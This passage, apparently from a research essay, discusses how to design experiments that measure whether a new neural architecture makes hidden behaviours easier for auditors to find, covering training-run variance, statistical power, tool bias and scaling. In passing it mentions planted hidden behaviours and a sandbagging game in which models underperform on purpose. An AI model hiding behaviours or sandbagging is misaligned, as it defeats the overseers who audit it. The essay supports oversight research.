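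Tests of single units are far cheaper. Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 comparing nine networks, whereas 1,170 hours of expert time at an assumed $100 per hour would cost $117,000, excluding the cost of training the models.

### Why one trained model of each kind is not enough

If researchers train each architecture only once, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or from the random values that training started with. Auditing the same networks more times doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show how much the results would vary if each architecture were trained again. Zimmermann and colleagues tested dozens of units in each of nine networks but did not train several copies of each, so their results are better evidence about those networks than about their architectures.

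A rough formula shows how much information is lost when several audits share a model:

equivalent independent audits = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of audits, m is the number per trained model, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between training runs. If ρ is 0.1, then 53 audits of one model are worth only about 8.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would never be worth more than ten. To get the equivalent of 106 independent audits, researchers would need:

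| Training runs of each architecture | Total audits | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no number is enough | – |
| 10 | about 203 | about 2,240 |
| 20 | about 130 | about 1,430 |
| 53 (one audit per model) | 106 | about 1,170 |

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate it. It may be lower for planted behaviours, since reordering the training data made little difference in Szablewski and colleagues' one test of this. Colin and colleagues' pilot found that testing more features did more to stabilise a whole model's score than testing each feature more often, which supports spreading the effort widely.

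Repeating only the fine-tuning would take less computing power, but it would replicate the planted behaviour and not the architecture's own training. Many full training runs are feasible with small models, but less so with sparse transformers, which need far more computing power.

### Results that would count against legibility

A result that isn't statistically significant does not by itself count against an architecture. With 66 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by 1.62 to that ratio multiplied by 1.62. An estimate of 1.0 gives an interval from 0.62 to 1.62, which rules out a doubling. An estimate of 1.3 gives an interval from 0.80 to 2.1, which is consistent with either a doubling or no advantage.

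Several other results would count against the claim even if auditors were faster on average:

- Auditors submit more wrong accounts with the new architecture, or report more hidden behaviours in models that have none.
- The advantage appears with planted behaviours but not with natural ones.
- Differences between training runs of the same architecture are as large as the difference between architectures.
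- The advantage is just as large when auditors can only chat with the models. The behaviours may then simply be more obvious in the new models, and their internal design would deserve no credit.
- The advantage shrinks as the models grow.

Researchers would need about 131 successful audits at each model size, or 262 in total, to detect that an architecture's twofold advantage in small models has disappeared in large ones. That is four times as many as a single comparison needs for the same statistical power. Comparing the advantage for planted and natural behaviours would take just as many. A smaller study could still report each result separately, but a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other would not prove that the two differ.

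### Does the experiment test the architecture or the tools?

Auditors examine a network through tools, so an apparent difference in legibility between architectures could come from the tools. Zimmermann and colleagues had this problem with synthetic images. Researchers had developed the method for generating these images mainly on GoogLeNet, and its best settings varied between networks and sometimes between units in the same layer. Zimmermann's team wrote a procedure to choose the settings for each unit, and left image transformers out of that part of the study because they found no method they trusted for them.

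*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examined four families of image model and proposes that explanations are more faithful when the method fits the architecture. The faithfulness of GradCAM, which marks important areas of a picture, depended on whether the model processed the image in a spatial hierarchy, not on whether it used attention. Using the same explanation method for every architecture could therefore make a legible one look obscure.

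The best way to check whether an architecture's display explains its advantage is to run the comparison twice, once with all auditors using the same basic tools and once with supporters of each architecture given the same budget to build the best tools they can. If the new architecture does better both times, its display is unlikely to explain the advantage. If it does better only with the tools built for it, the result supports the combination of architecture and tools, which may be all a developer needs.

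No experiment can rule out that the losing architecture is legible with a tool nobody has found yet. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this possibility in theory, but say they used the two best and most widely used methods available. A claim about an architecture's legibility should therefore say which tools the auditors had.

### Familiarity with ordinary transformers

Interpretability researchers have spent years studying ordinary transformers, and a few days of training on a new design would not remove that advantage. Experimenters could include capable programmers who have studied neither architecture, and check whether the gap between architectures changes as auditors gain practice.

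Auditors have more experience with transformers, which biases the comparison against the new architecture. A win for the new architecture is therefore more convincing, but a loss may only mean that the auditors needed more practice.

### Growth in model size

An architecture that is legible in a small model may not stay legible in a large one. Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method scales well, complex behaviours in more capable models would produce extremely large and complicated circuits. They also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Madsen and colleagues are more optimistic. Their measurements cover a thousandfold range of computing power but include no audits.

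Researchers can test models of several sizes to see whether the architecture's advantage in legibility holds. Even an advantage that stays steady up to eight billion parameters might not hold at a hundred times that size. The claim should therefore state the range of sizes tested, and developers should repeat the experiment for much larger models.

### Designing for the test

Once a test becomes well known, designers may produce models that pass it without being easier to explain in general. For example, they could make a model's representations of the usual planted behaviours unusually obvious. Testers can make this harder by keeping the behaviours secret until the designers have submitted their final models, and they should use new ones each round. Natural behaviours also help, because designers cannot easily predict which ones an outside search will find.

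The designers' own audits are weaker evidence, even if the designers are honest. After their sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found several techniques that looked promising, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. They say this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game.

### Auditors who work with AI

Testing unaided people may be irrelevant if future auditors will always have AI assistants. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in fields such as medicine or law question a model, get explanations in terms of their own field and order corrections, without knowing how AI works internally. Gao and colleagues also think people may need automated help to understand the circuits in larger sparse models.

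The experiment should also include auditors with AI assistants, using the same assistant for both architectures. Testing the assistant alone would not be enough, because Anthropic found with AuditBench that AI auditors often fail to use accurate evidence. The person should also have to predict the effects of unseen interventions without the assistant. Otherwise, they could score well by passing on the assistant's answers without understanding the model themselves.

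AI assistants may be biased towards ordinary transformers too, since their training data probably contains far more about transformers than about any new design. And because AI audits cost so little, researchers can try many versions of an experiment and report only the one that works. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that the possible combinations of prompts, models and settings far outnumber the choices researchers usually face in studies of people. Researchers who use AI assistants should therefore also fix each assistant's model, instructions and settings before the experiment begins.
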